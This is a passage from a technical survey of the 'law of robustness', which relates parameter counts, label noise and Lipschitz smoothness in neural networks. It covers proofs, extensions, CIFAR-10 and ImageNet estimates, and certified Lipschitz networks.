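Here ψ is the activation function, such as ReLU. The data are n random points on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and a coin flip gives each point the label +1 or −1. There is no pattern to learn, so the network has to memorize the labels. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that, with high probability, every such network that fits all the labels satisfies

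Lip(f) ≥ c · √(n/k)

for some constant c > 0.

About n/d neurons are enough to fit the labels, since each neuron has roughly d adjustable weights. The conjecture implies that a network this small has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √d. Keeping the constant from growing with n or d takes about n neurons, d times as many.

A smooth network with n neurons is easy to build. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly perpendicular to each other, so each one can have its own neuron:

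f(x) = Σ 10 · y_i · ReLU(x_i·x − 0.9)

Neuron i outputs zero except near x_i, where its contribution reaches exactly y_i. The network fits every label, and its slope never exceeds 10. If the conjecture is true, no smooth two-layer network can memorize random labels with many fewer neurons than one per example.

Bubeck and colleagues proved only special cases of the conjecture, including the case where n is about the same size as d. They also proved a weaker version that replaces the Lipschitz constant with a quantity computed from the weight matrix. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) proved the conjecture for two-layer networks with bounded weights.

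*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) later proved the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for networks with unlimited weights and ReLU or other piecewise-linear activations. Earlier proofs covered the space of possible weights with a finite grid, which is impossible if weights can be arbitrarily large. Shmalo covered the space of functions instead.

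A ReLU neuron makes the function's slope jump along a flat boundary. Neurons with different boundaries can't cancel each other's jumps everywhere, so a function with Lipschitz constant L has no jump larger than 2L. This limits every number needed to describe the function, however large the original weights were. The proof does not work for points on a circle, where a boundary is just a pair of points, or extend to smooth activations.

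### The theorem for any parametrized class

Bubeck and Sellke proved a much more general law, which covers deep networks and almost any other class of functions with p adjustable parameters. In simplified form:

if (1/n) · Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² ≤ σ² − ε, then Lip(f) ≥ roughly (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

The left side of the condition is the mean squared error on the n training points. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label given the input, and ε is how far the training error falls below σ². "Roughly" means up to constant and logarithmic factors. With high probability over the choice of training set, the bound holds for all functions in the class at once, so it does not depend on the optimizer, the loss or any attacks used in training.

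For a two-layer network with k neurons, p is about k·d, so √(nd/p) matches the conjectured √(n/k). Fitting the labels takes about n parameters, but keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 as well takes about n·d. Gao and colleagues had already found that the VC dimension of a class that can robustly fit any labels is also of order n·d.

The factor ε/σ can make the bound much smaller. For a perfect fit, ε = σ², so the factor is σ. In a two-class task where a random fraction q of the ±1 labels is flipped, σ² = 4q(1 − q). *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabeled. If those errors were random flips between two classes, σ would be about 0.36, and the bound for a perfect fit would be about a third of √(nd/p).

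### Why the theorem needs noise, isoperimetry and bounded weights

The law of robustness depends on label noise. Without noise, the correct function may be simple and smooth. If two classes form well-separated clusters, a linear function with d + 1 parameters can separate a million points with a gentle slope, so no lower bound of this kind could hold. With noise, some labels contradict the pattern around them, and a function that fits them has to bend. The law therefore doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke connect this to early stopping, which other researchers had already found useful against robust overfitting.

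**Isoperimetry.** In this theorem, isoperimetry means that smooth functions of a random input are almost constant. For every bounded function with Lipschitz constant L, and every t ≥ 0, the inputs must satisfy

P( |f(x) − mean of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −d·t² / (2cL²) )

where c is a constant. Take L = 1 and c = 1. In 3,072 dimensions, the function differs from its mean by 0.1 or more in fewer than one in two million draws. In 10 dimensions, the right-hand side is 1.9, which gives no information about a probability.

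Gaussian distributions satisfy the isoperimetry condition, as do uniform distributions on spheres, cubes and some positively curved surfaces. Photographs probably occupy a region with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. If that region has enough curvature, the law holds with the region's dimension in place of d. The theorem also allows mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, such as one for each class, if n is large enough. Whether photographs come close to any of these models is an empirical question.

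The law of robustness needs bounded weights because a single real number with unlimited digits can encode any amount of information. A class with one parameter could use it as an index into a list of smooth functions, one for every possible labeling. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network that has a contrived activation function and one adjustable parameter, which ranges up to 2^(2^d). For up to 2^d/100 random points, the network can match at least three quarters of random labels with a Lipschitz constant of order d^1.5. With p = 1, the law would require a constant of order √(nd), which is exponentially larger in d when n is close to 2^d/100.

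The limit on the size of the weights appears only inside a logarithm, so the weights can grow polynomially with n and d while weakening the bound only slightly. For networks on a computer, the version of the theorem for finite classes applies without any limit on the weights. A network with p weights of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32p) possible settings, and the natural logarithm of this number is about 22p.

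For a network with D layers, the simplest form of the bound is √(nd/(Dp)), which seems to favor using parameters for depth rather than width. Bubeck and Sellke are cautious about this reading because the factor D nearly disappears if the product of the layers' operator norms stays moderate. They also know of no network whose Lipschitz constant is small enough, compared with that product, for depth to give the full advantage.

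### The proof in the simplest case

Suppose the labels are random signs and the function must fit them exactly. Leaving out constants, the proof has six steps.

1. Choose one function f with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data.
2. At least one of the labels, +1 or −1, differs from the mean of f by 1 or more. Suppose it is +1.
3. By isoperimetry, the chance that f equals +1 at a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²).
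4. About half the n points have the label +1, and they are independent. The chance that f fits all of them is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).
5. In a class of N functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times as large, or exp(log N − nd/L²). This is the union bound.
6. A class with p bounded parameters is infinite, but rounding the parameters to a fine grid barely changes any output and leaves about exp(p) functions, up to logarithms in the exponent. If p is much smaller than nd/L², almost certainly none of them fits.

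A fit therefore requires L to be at least about √(nd/p).

For an approximate fit, write each label as y_i = g(x_i) + z_i, where g is the true average label and z_i is the noise. The squared error at one point is

(f − g)² − 2z(f − g) + z²

The average of z² is close to σ², and (f − g)² is never negative. A training error of σ² − ε therefore requires the average of z(f − g) to be at least about ε/2. Since g doesn't depend on the noise, f must be correlated with it.

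A function chosen in advance is unlikely to have an average correlation of ε/2 with the noise. By isoperimetry, its values vary around their mean by about L/√d, so its average correlation with the noise over n points is typically about σL/√(nd). The chance that it reaches ε/2 is about exp(−ε²nd/(σ²L²)). A union bound over exp(p) functions then gives the factor ε/σ in the theorem.

Bubeck and Sellke also use the argument to bound the difference between training and test error. For functions with Lipschitz constant L, the difference is at most of order L·√(p/(nd)), or 1/√n if that is larger. With ten parameters per training point, 3,072 dimensions and L = 1, the first expression is about 0.06. A function class with far more parameters than training points can therefore generalize if its functions have a small Lipschitz constant.

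### A smooth function that reaches the bound

A lower bound could be far too low, so Bubeck and Sellke also construct a function that nearly attains it. It puts a bump on each training point:

f(x) = Σ y_i · g(‖x − x_i‖)

Here g is 1 at distance zero and falls to 0 farther away. If n is at most polynomial in d, n random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least 1 apart. Bumps of radius 1/2 then never overlap, and a bump that falls evenly from 1 to 0 over that distance has a slope of 2. The function is defined by d coordinates and a label for each point, so it has n(d + 1) parameters, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10.

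With fewer parameters, the construction gives a steeper function. Projecting the points onto a random subspace with d̃ = p/n dimensions multiplies the distances between them by about √(d̃/d). The bumps must narrow by the same factor, so their slope grows to about √(d/d̃) = √(nd/p). The construction works as long as d̃ is at least of order log n, and in that range its slope matches the theorem's lower bound up to constant and logarithmic factors.

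With n·d parameters, a smooth fit is possible, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will find one or that the fit will classify test images well. For example, a function that outputs zero for any image not close to a training image can be smooth and fit the training set, but it is useless for classifying new photographs.

### Distilling a large network into a small one

Distillation trains a small network to copy the outputs of a large one. The law of robustness still applies to the small network, even if the large one was trained to be smooth, because the theorem covers every function that the small network can represent. Distillation may find better weights than ordinary training does, but if the small network fits the noisy training labels with those weights, its slope is subject to the same bound.

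Pruning is harder to deal with, because the choice of which weights to keep can itself carry information about the labels. Bubeck and Sellke cover this case with a version of the law for networks that use at most s of p possible parameters. The p in the bound becomes roughly s·log p, so the bound depends only logarithmically on the size of the original network. Making the original network a thousand times larger, from 267 million to 267 billion parameters, weakens the bound for the pruned network by at most 14%. Pruning could substantially weaken the bound only if the original network were exponentially large.

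A network distilled from a larger one can still be smooth if it doesn't fit the label noise. The larger network's outputs may leave out some of the errors in the original labels, and the law does not limit the smoothness of a distilled network whose training error on those labels stays at or above the noise level.

### The numbers for CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. The next table gives √(nd/p) for images scaled to length 1, ignoring constants, logarithms and the factor ε/σ.

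| Parameters | Comparison | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | one per training image | 55 |
| 36.5 million | WRN-28-10 | 2.1 |
| 53 million | close to WRN-28-12 | 1.7 |
| 154 million | n·d | 1.0 |
| 267 million | WRN-70-16 | 0.76 |

The last value is trivial. Two images of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so a function that outputs +1 on one and −1 on the other has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, however many parameters it has.

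The figure of 154 million parameters is for a nearly optimal Lipschitz constant, but resisting the usual attack may take much less smoothness. An attack that changes every pixel by 8/255 moves an image with pixel values around 0.5 by about 6% of its length. If the score on that image is exactly 1, a Lipschitz constant below about 16 is enough to prevent a change of class. Under the same simplifications, the law rules out a Lipschitz constant of 16 only for models with fewer than about 600,000 parameters.

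If the omitted factors are included, with a noise level of σ = 0.36 and a perfect fit, the values 55, 1.7 and 0.76 fall to about 20, 0.6 and 0.3.

The constants matter even more. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves the theorem with every constant written out:

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/512) · √(nd/(cQ))

Q is p times a logarithm that is at least 3.9, plus a small term for the failure probability. With 50,000 parameters, completely random labels and c = 1, this bound is below 0.06. It exceeds the trivial value of 1 only for classes with fewer than about 150 parameters. Peter did not try to optimize the constants, and the true ones may be far better. The proof establishes how the smallest possible slope scales with n, d and p, and the threshold of 154 million parameters for CIFAR-10 is an extrapolation from that scaling.

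### Data without isoperimetry

Yihan Wu, Huang and Zhang removed the isoperimetry assumption. For any distribution inside a ball of radius 1, a function with Lipschitz constant L still stays fairly close to its mean, but the exponent no longer contains d. The proof otherwise follows similar steps and gives

Lip(f) ≥ roughly ε · √(n/p)

This result holds for every norm, including the l-infinity norm usual for attacks, while the theorem of Bubeck and Sellke is stated for Euclidean distance. However, its bound is weaker by a factor of √d. Ignoring ε, the CIFAR-10 bound falls from 55 to 1 for 50,000 parameters and from 1.7 to 0.03 for 53 million.

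Yihan Wu and colleagues present this as a proof of the 2020 conjecture for networks with bounded weights. But their p is the number of parameters, not the number of neurons used in the conjecture. A two-layer network has about d parameters per neuron, so their bound is weaker than the conjecture by a factor of √d.

Peter shows that fitting below the noise level takes about nε² parameters, up to constants and logarithms, no matter how steep the function is. Yihan Wu and colleagues had made the same observation in an earlier version of their paper. Their bound, ε·√(n/p), equals 1 at p = nε² and falls as p grows, so it is nearly trivial, never much above a constant wherever such a fit exists.

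They also suggest that about n parameters, instead of n·d, may be enough for a robust fit on general data. This doesn't follow from a weaker lower bound, and Bubeck and Sellke's theorem rules it out for isoperimetric data in many dimensions. It may hold for data with few effective dimensions, for which n·d is not much larger than n.

Their other bound applies to any function at all, with any number of parameters:

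Lip(f) ≥ roughly ε · n^(1/d)

As more points fill a ball of fixed size, points with conflicting labels get closer together, and a function that fits them must be steeper. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the effect is negligible, but in 10 dimensions it would be about 3. Yihan Wu and colleagues conclude that very large training sets can hurt robustness. Their conclusion applies only to functions that fit the label noise, so it does not contradict the CIFAR-10 experiments in which more training images raised robust accuracy.

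Peter relaxes the isoperimetry assumption less drastically and keeps the rate √(nd/p). He allows the probability of a deviation t to shrink like exp(−t) instead of exp(−t²). This covers log-concave distributions, a broad family whose densities have a single peak, though the bound is then weaker by a factor of √(log d). Bubeck and Sellke had expected only the weaker rate n√d/p under a similar condition.

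In exchange, Q must be at most 61n. For CIFAR-10, this limits the class to fewer than a million parameters, far fewer than WRN-28-10 has and far fewer than the n·d at which a nearly optimal slope becomes possible. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because Peter constructs a class so large that one of its functions fits the random labels by chance, even though every function in the class has a smaller slope than the law would require.

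He also improves the result for mixtures. The original theorem uses the worst concentration constant c among the components, while his uses their weighted average. If nine of ten equally common components have c = 1 and one has c = 100, the bound becomes about three times as large. The proof assumes that, given the input, knowing the component gives no further information about the label.

Finally, Peter proves the same rate for inputs that form a Markov chain, in which each input depends on the one before it. Here Q must be below n/2,700, a much stricter condition, so the result covers only classes with far fewer parameters than data points. It leaves open whether the law holds for large networks trained on dependent data.

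### Several classes and other losses

The basic theorem covers functions with a single output and the squared error, whereas a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten outputs and is usually trained with cross-entropy. Bubeck and Sellke extend their argument to any bounded loss that changes smoothly enough with the prediction. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2025) prove a version that allows several outputs and applies to Bregman divergences, a family that includes the squared error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is closely related to cross-entropy.

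More outputs make the bound weaker. According to Peter, Das and colleagues' version for K outputs and squared error divides the bound by K and needs a training set that grows like K³. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, K³ is a million, or 20 times the number of training images, ignoring constants. Peter's own theorem for squared error divides the bound by √K, which is 10 for CIFAR-100, and the amount of data it needs does not grow with K. If the noise does not depend on the input, the factor √K disappears.

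### Classifiers that jump from one class to another

A classifier's final decision changes abruptly at the boundary between two classes, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Using the Lipschitz constant of the scores behind the decision does not solve this, because that constant depends on the scale of the scores. von Berg and colleagues therefore drop the assumption that the function is Lipschitz in its input, which lets their analysis cover, for example, networks with rounded weights and activations. They instead measure the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier assigns to another class, which they call class stability, S. Class stability is a distance, whereas perturbation stability is a share of images.

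Their law applies when a classifier's training error is at least ε below R*, the lowest true error that any classifier in the class can achieve. R* takes over the role of the label noise, and the error is simply the share of wrong answers. With high probability, every such classifier satisfies

S < roughly (1/ε) · √(p/(nd))

or a value of order 1/√d, if that is larger. Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class and must be at least n. If p is close to n, the average distance is at most of order 1/√d, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10 before constants. An average distance near 1 again takes about n·d parameters.

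This law describes typical inputs better than the original, because a single steep spot far from the data cannot make an average distance small. But it needs mild conditions on the shapes of the two class regions and of the input space. Without them, the bound weakens to order p/(n√d), and about n√d parameters might be enough. For CIFAR-10, that would be 2.8 million parameters instead of 154 million.

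The proof also requires a finite class. This excludes little in practice, since networks with 32-bit weights form a finite class with p about 22 times the number of weights. The grid argument fails for real-valued weights because a tiny change in a weight can reverse almost every decision. For example, the score w·tanh(x) changes sign at every nonzero x when w moves from 0.001 to −0.001.

Von Berg and colleagues handle infinite function classes by dividing the average size of the score by its Lipschitz constant. By the margin argument, this ratio is at most S, and they prove nearly the same law for it. The classifier can still be discontinuous at the decision boundary, but its scores must again be Lipschitz.

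## Does the law of robustness describe the networks people train?

Under the law of robustness, a smooth fit to n training images of dimension d takes about n·d parameters, so a network with far fewer should not be robust. Bubeck and Sellke compared this figure with real networks in a discussion they call "highly speculative".

### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so n·d is about 47 million. But images of digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent directions, so Bubeck and Sellke replace d with the number of these directions, called the effective dimension. They cite published estimates slightly above 10 for MNIST but allow for 15 to 150, which gives a prediction of 10^6 to 10^7 parameters.

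Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with an experiment by Mądry and colleagues in which the smallest MNIST networks gave every image the same label. Robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reaches about 95% at 3 million. This observed range overlaps with the lower part of the predicted one. Bubeck and Sellke consider the law far more accurate here than the classical rule of one parameter per training image, but that depends on which end of the observed range is used. The jump comes at about 3 times the classical figure of 60,000 parameters and about one-fifth of the law's lowest estimate.

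For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assumed 14 million images with about 200,000 pixel values each and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller. Under these assumptions, the law implies that a robust network needs 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, whereas robust ImageNet networks at the time had 10^8 to 10^9. They suggested that good robust models for ImageNet might not exist yet because networks were a couple of orders of magnitude too small.

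Both inputs are open to question. The 14 million figure is about the size of the full ImageNet collection, but most robust networks are trained on the much smaller ImageNet-1K. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a published estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is about 40, not 2,000. The next table shows how much the prediction changes.

| Training images | n·d with effective dimension 40 | n·d with effective dimension 2,000 |
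|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 1.28 million | 5 × 10^7 | 2.6 × 10^9 |
| Full ImageNet, 14 million | 5.6 × 10^8 | 2.8 × 10^10 |
| DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 5 × 10^10 | 2.6 × 10^12 |

One reason to prefer a higher dimension than 40 is that isoperimetry depends on scale as well as dimension. Points on a d-dimensional sphere of radius r < 1 behave as if they had d/r² dimensions. If the images of one class vary in 40 directions but only within a radius of 0.1, they behave as if they had 4,000 dimensions.

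Recent networks don't settle the question. Swin-L, with 198 million parameters, reached 59.6% robust accuracy after training on ImageNet-1K. Depending on the dimension used, it has either four times as many parameters as the law requires or one-thirteenth as many. ViT-g, with about a billion parameters, reached 71.0% after training on DataComp-1B, where the law requires at least 50 times as many parameters as the network has. The more robust network is therefore further from meeting the law's requirement.

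### What the law bounds and what experiments measure

The law relates a function's error on its training set to its Lipschitz constant, while the experiments measure accuracy on attacked test images. Bubeck and Sellke connect the two by assuming that a small robust test error implies a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant. They call the relationship between these three quantities a "fantastic open problem".

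Part of this assumption can fail even in a simple case. Mądry and colleagues found that their robust MNIST network had learned to threshold the pixels. Suppose a filter outputs 0 for every pixel darker than half brightness and 1 for every brighter one. Changing a black or white pixel by 0.3 doesn't change the output, so the filter is perfectly robust to such changes on black-and-white images. Its slope is infinite at half brightness, but no pixel in these images reaches that value, even after the change.

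We also can't safely infer that a network that is smooth around its training images will be robust on test images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues may well have been smooth enough around its training images, but it still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images.

The norms also differ, since the law uses Euclidean distance and the experiments limit the change to each pixel. Bubeck and Sellke believe a variant of the law holds for the l-infinity norm, but the version that Yihan Wu and colleagues proved for every norm is weaker by a factor of √d.

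The noise level is perhaps the least certain input. In the theorem, σ² is the variance of the label given the image, and almost no MNIST digit has an ambiguous label. Bubeck and Sellke suggest reading σ² more loosely, as the error rate of a reasonably good ordinary classifier, which is about 2% for MNIST. But their estimate leaves out the theorem's factor ε/σ. With that factor, the bound for a perfect fit falls to 1 at σ²·n·d parameters instead of n·d. For σ² = 0.02, this lowers the MNIST prediction from 10^6–10^7 parameters to between 20,000 and 200,000. The prediction moves from the top of the experimentally observed range to the bottom, so the agreement with experiment is loose.

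### Models that stay non-robust at any size

The law gives only a *necessary* condition, so training a large network may not produce a smooth function. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, tested how much this matters in two simplified models where they could calculate the result of training.

They measured the sensitivity of a function f at a new test point z:

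S(z) = ‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖

An attacker who moves z by a small fraction δ of its length can change the output by about δ·S(z). A model counts as robust if S stays bounded as the data and the model grow. S reflects the effect of an attack on a test image better than the Lipschitz constant does, because it depends on the slope at typical points instead of the steepest slope anywhere.

Their first model is random features, a two-layer network whose k hidden neurons keep their random starting weights. Training adjusts only the output weights, so the model has k parameters. When k is much larger than both n and d, gradient descent fits the training labels exactly. Bombari and colleagues proved that the sensitivity is then at least of order n^(1/6), however large k becomes. The number of neurons drops out in three steps:

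1. The fitted function contains a part that comes from the label noise. This part makes S at least half the noise level times ‖z‖ times the size of a matrix that doesn't depend on the labels.
2. The size of that matrix is at least roughly a ratio. The numerator measures how strongly the gradient at z lines up with the features of the training points. The denominator is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of similarities between the training points.
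3. The numerator grows like k·√(n/d), and the denominator grows at most like k·n/d. The k cancels and leaves √(d/n), which becomes d/√n after multiplying by ‖z‖ = √d.

If n is well below d^1.5, d/√n is larger than n^(1/6). The law's bound, √(nd/k), tends to zero as k grows, so it does not reveal that these models are fragile.

The second model is a two-layer network in the neural tangent kernel setting, with an *even* activation function, one that gives the same output for x and −x, such as x². Bombari and colleagues proved that its sensitivity after training is at most of order

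log k · √(nd/p)

which matches the law's lower bound apart from the logarithm. Such a model becomes robust at about n·d parameters, as the law would suggest.

The activation function seems to make the difference. The result for random features requires an activation whose average slope over Gaussian inputs isn't zero, which is true of tanh but not of x². In experiments on artificial data, and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, sensitivity with x² kept falling as models grew, but with tanh it tended to level off. For tangent-kernel models on artificial data, it leveled off with tanh at about ten times the values with x², so two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in robustness.

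Neither theorem covers a realistic image task. The tangent-kernel result requires the width to be at most of order d, and robustness requires the width to exceed n, so there must be fewer training images than pixel values per image. CIFAR-10 has about 16 times as many images as pixel values. The random-features result requires n to be below d^1.5 by several logarithmic factors, and CIFAR-10 fails this condition too. Both results concern ordinary training. Adversarial training produces a different function from the same class, and that function may be smoother.

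### From smoothness to robust test error

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up the open problem of linking the law to robust test error. Their starting point is a short argument about the squared error. If f has Lipschitz constant L, an attacker who can move an image a distance ρ changes the output by at most Lρ. The robust training error is therefore at most

(√(clean training error) + Lρ)²

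On new data, no function can have an error below the noise level σ², with or without an attacker. If f fits its training set to an error of σ² − ε, the difference between its robust test error and its robust training error is at least

σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)²

Suppose σ is 0.36 as before, so that σ² = 0.13, and f fits every training label. With Lρ = 0.1, the robust training error is at most 0.01 and the robust test error is at least 0.13. A smooth function that memorizes noise must therefore generalize badly under attack, meaning that its robust error is much higher on test data than on training data. But this lower bound on test error comes entirely from the noise and is the same for every function.

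More and colleagues then asked how large L must be for such a function to exist. They used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs. For the whole class of functions, they get the same rate as Yihan Wu and colleagues, n^(1/d). For only the functions with a small robust loss, the lower bound on L also depends on the attacker's reach ρ. Their formula implies that this bound never exceeds (σ − √(σ² − ε))/ρ, however many images the training set contains.

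The local bound is useful only if ε is larger than 2C·n^(−1/d), where C is a constant that depends on the dimension. For CIFAR-10, n^(−1/d) is 0.996, and halving it would take 2^3072 times as many images. For the bound to be useful for a perfect fit at σ² = 0.13, C would have to be below about 0.065, which is unlikely given the size of the constants in the proof.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in these bounds, and More and colleagues note that it enters only with a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry. Their work therefore connects smoothness with robust generalization but leaves open how network size affects robust test error. They leave experiments to future work.

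### Networks that never fit the noise

The networks with the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 pose a different problem for the law. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WRN-94-16, which has 366 million parameters, on 300 million distinct generated images, so √(nd/p) is about 50. For WRN-28-10 trained on the 50,000 original images, it is about 2. WRN-94-16 is far more robust, even though the law, applied without checking its condition, would predict that the larger training set forces a much steeper function.

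The explanation may be that the theorem applies only when training error is below the noise level. When a network trains on each image only once or twice, its error on the next batch is close to its error on new images, and no function can have an average error on new images below σ². One pass over an image is also unlikely to be enough for the network to memorize a wrong label. Its training error on generated images therefore probably never falls below the noise level, in which case the law places no limit on its smoothness. Testing this inference would require measuring the final training error and the label noise of the generated images.

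The real CIFAR-10 photographs in the training set are an exception. They made up an eighth of the images in that run, so the network saw each of the 50,000 photographs more than a thousand times and may have memorized their labels. The law does apply to them, but with n = 50,000 and 366 million parameters its bound is 0.65, which is below the trivial value of 1.

Either way, the law doesn't explain why larger networks did better in those experiments. They could have improved by learning the true pattern more accurately, which takes capacity for reasons unrelated to label noise.

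### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

The law concerns the Lipschitz constant, which nobody can compute exactly for an ordinary large network. Some researchers instead build networks whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance, and these come closest to a direct test. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the margin argument for more than two classes. If the scores have Lipschitz constant L in the Euclidean norm, no perturbation shorter than

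(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

can change the predicted class. Suppose L = 1 and the winning class leads by 0.3. The guaranteed radius is 0.21, which covers the common test budget of 36/255 (0.14) but not 72/255 (0.28). Computing it takes one pass through the network and no attack.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the budget. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas AutoAttack gives an upper bound. The two accuracies are hard to compare here because the budgets differ so much. An l-infinity attack of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, about twelve times the certified budget of 36/255.

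Designers control L by making every layer 1-Lipschitz. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so the whole network is also 1-Lipschitz. The usual choice is an orthogonal weight matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without changing any distance. If some layers shrink distances, the true Lipschitz constant is below 1 and the certificate is smaller than the real distance to the decision boundary.

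For such networks it helps to turn the law around. Solving for ε gives

ε ≤ roughly σ · L · √(p/(nd))

When its Lipschitz constant L is small, a network with few parameters can push its training error only slightly below the noise level. The law therefore limits how much noise a small, smooth network can memorize, but not how well it can learn the true pattern.

### Is it capacity or data that these networks lack?

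Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, cite the law as a reason to make certified networks larger, but found that the best earlier design, LiResNet, gained little from growing beyond about a dozen blocks and 512 channels. At that size it could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training set.

Hu, Leino and colleagues suspect that small inaccuracies in the layers' bounds multiply. As an invented example, suppose each layer has a true Lipschitz constant of 0.9 and a bound of 1. The true constant is then 0.28 across 12 layers and 0.005 across 50, while the bound stays at 1. A deep network would be far smoother than its certificate requires, which wastes capacity. They therefore left the stack of convolutional blocks unchanged and added eight wide, fully connected orthogonal layers at the end, with about 34 million parameters. On CIFAR-10 this network reached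 87.0% clean accuracy and 78.1% certified accuracy at 36/255, up from 82.1% and 70.0% for the earlier LiResNet.

Better data accounts for part of this gain. Both networks trained on generated images, but the newer images came from a better generator (FID 1.79 instead of 3.27), and the researchers discarded the 20% that another classifier rated as the worst matches for their labels. The comparison doesn't separate the two changes.

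Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that data is the main constraint. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets to keep total compute constant. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy at 36/255. More compute alone helped much less. They also cite several papers in which generated images raised robust accuracy, including *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023).

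They tested capacity directly by trying to overfit an eight-layer fully connected 1-Lipschitz network. After 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, it had almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 *training* images, even at a radius of 1, but much worse accuracy on the test images at every radius. LiResNet's failure to overfit may therefore reflect its design, the loss or the length of training, and doesn't show that smooth networks lack the capacity to fit this training set.

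This result is compatible with the law. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 28, so a radius of 1 is under 4% of that length. Rescaled to images of length 1, a function that outputs +1 or −1 on the training images can have a Lipschitz constant of 28 and still guarantee this radius. Ignoring constants, logarithms and noise, the law rules out such a function only for networks with fewer than about four parameters per training image, or 200,000 parameters for CIFAR-10 and about 5 million for ImageNet-1K. Certified networks have many times more, so the law's requirement does not limit their certified accuracy at these budgets.

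Prach and Lampert also give a theoretical reason why robustness needs data. In their example, all but one of the coordinates are +1 or −1, and a fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a label to every pattern of these coordinates. The last coordinate reveals the label through a tiny signal. An ordinary classifier can use this signal, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier must compute the label from the rule. Because the rule is arbitrary, it can be learned only by seeing each pattern. With 50,000 examples their construction uses 23 coordinates, which allow about 4.2 million patterns. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these, and any method can only guess on the rest, so no learning method exceeds 51% robust accuracy on average over the possible rules. Nakkiran's second task had the same structure, except that its rule was hard to compute rather than hard to learn.

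CIFAR-10 has a milder form of this structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on what remained still reached about 85% test accuracy. The faint patterns in the remaining variance generalize well, but a small perturbation can overwrite them, so a robust network has to rely on other features that take more examples to learn.

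They expect larger networks to help once training sets grow by a few orders of magnitude. Their experiments vary the data and the compute, so they don't show how certified accuracy changes with model size.

### Certified networks with up to two billion parameters

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) provides that missing comparison. Earlier methods recomputed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights at every step or added a penalty to keep the Lipschitz constant small, and both were slow. LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices orthogonal throughout training by multiplying each one by a small rotation at every update. Because large networks use small learning rates, a few terms of a power series approximate this rotation well, and one exact correction per epoch removes the accumulated error. To combine information from neighboring parts of the image, LipNeXt shifts some channels by one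 position instead of using convolutions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson proved that, among convolutions that treat each channel separately, only such shifts (with a possible change of sign) preserve all distances.

The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three perturbation budgets. BRONet is an earlier orthogonal network that other researchers trained at the same size with and without generated images.

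| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| BRONet | 68 | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
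| LipNeXt | 512 | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at the smallest budget by 2.0, but lowered certified accuracy at the largest budget by 2.6. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute the loss to robust overfitting on a small training set. At a fixed size of 256 million parameters, adding generated images raised certified accuracy by 6.0 points at the smallest budget and 11.6 at the largest. With those images, doubling the parameters raised certified accuracy at every budget, by 0.6 to 2.5 points, and clean accuracy by 4.5, so the gap between them widened.

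The ImageNet experiments varied the width at a fixed depth of 32 layers, using 400 of the classes and a budget of 1. Each step in this table roughly doubles the number of parameters.

| Width | Parameters (millions, approximate) | Clean | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
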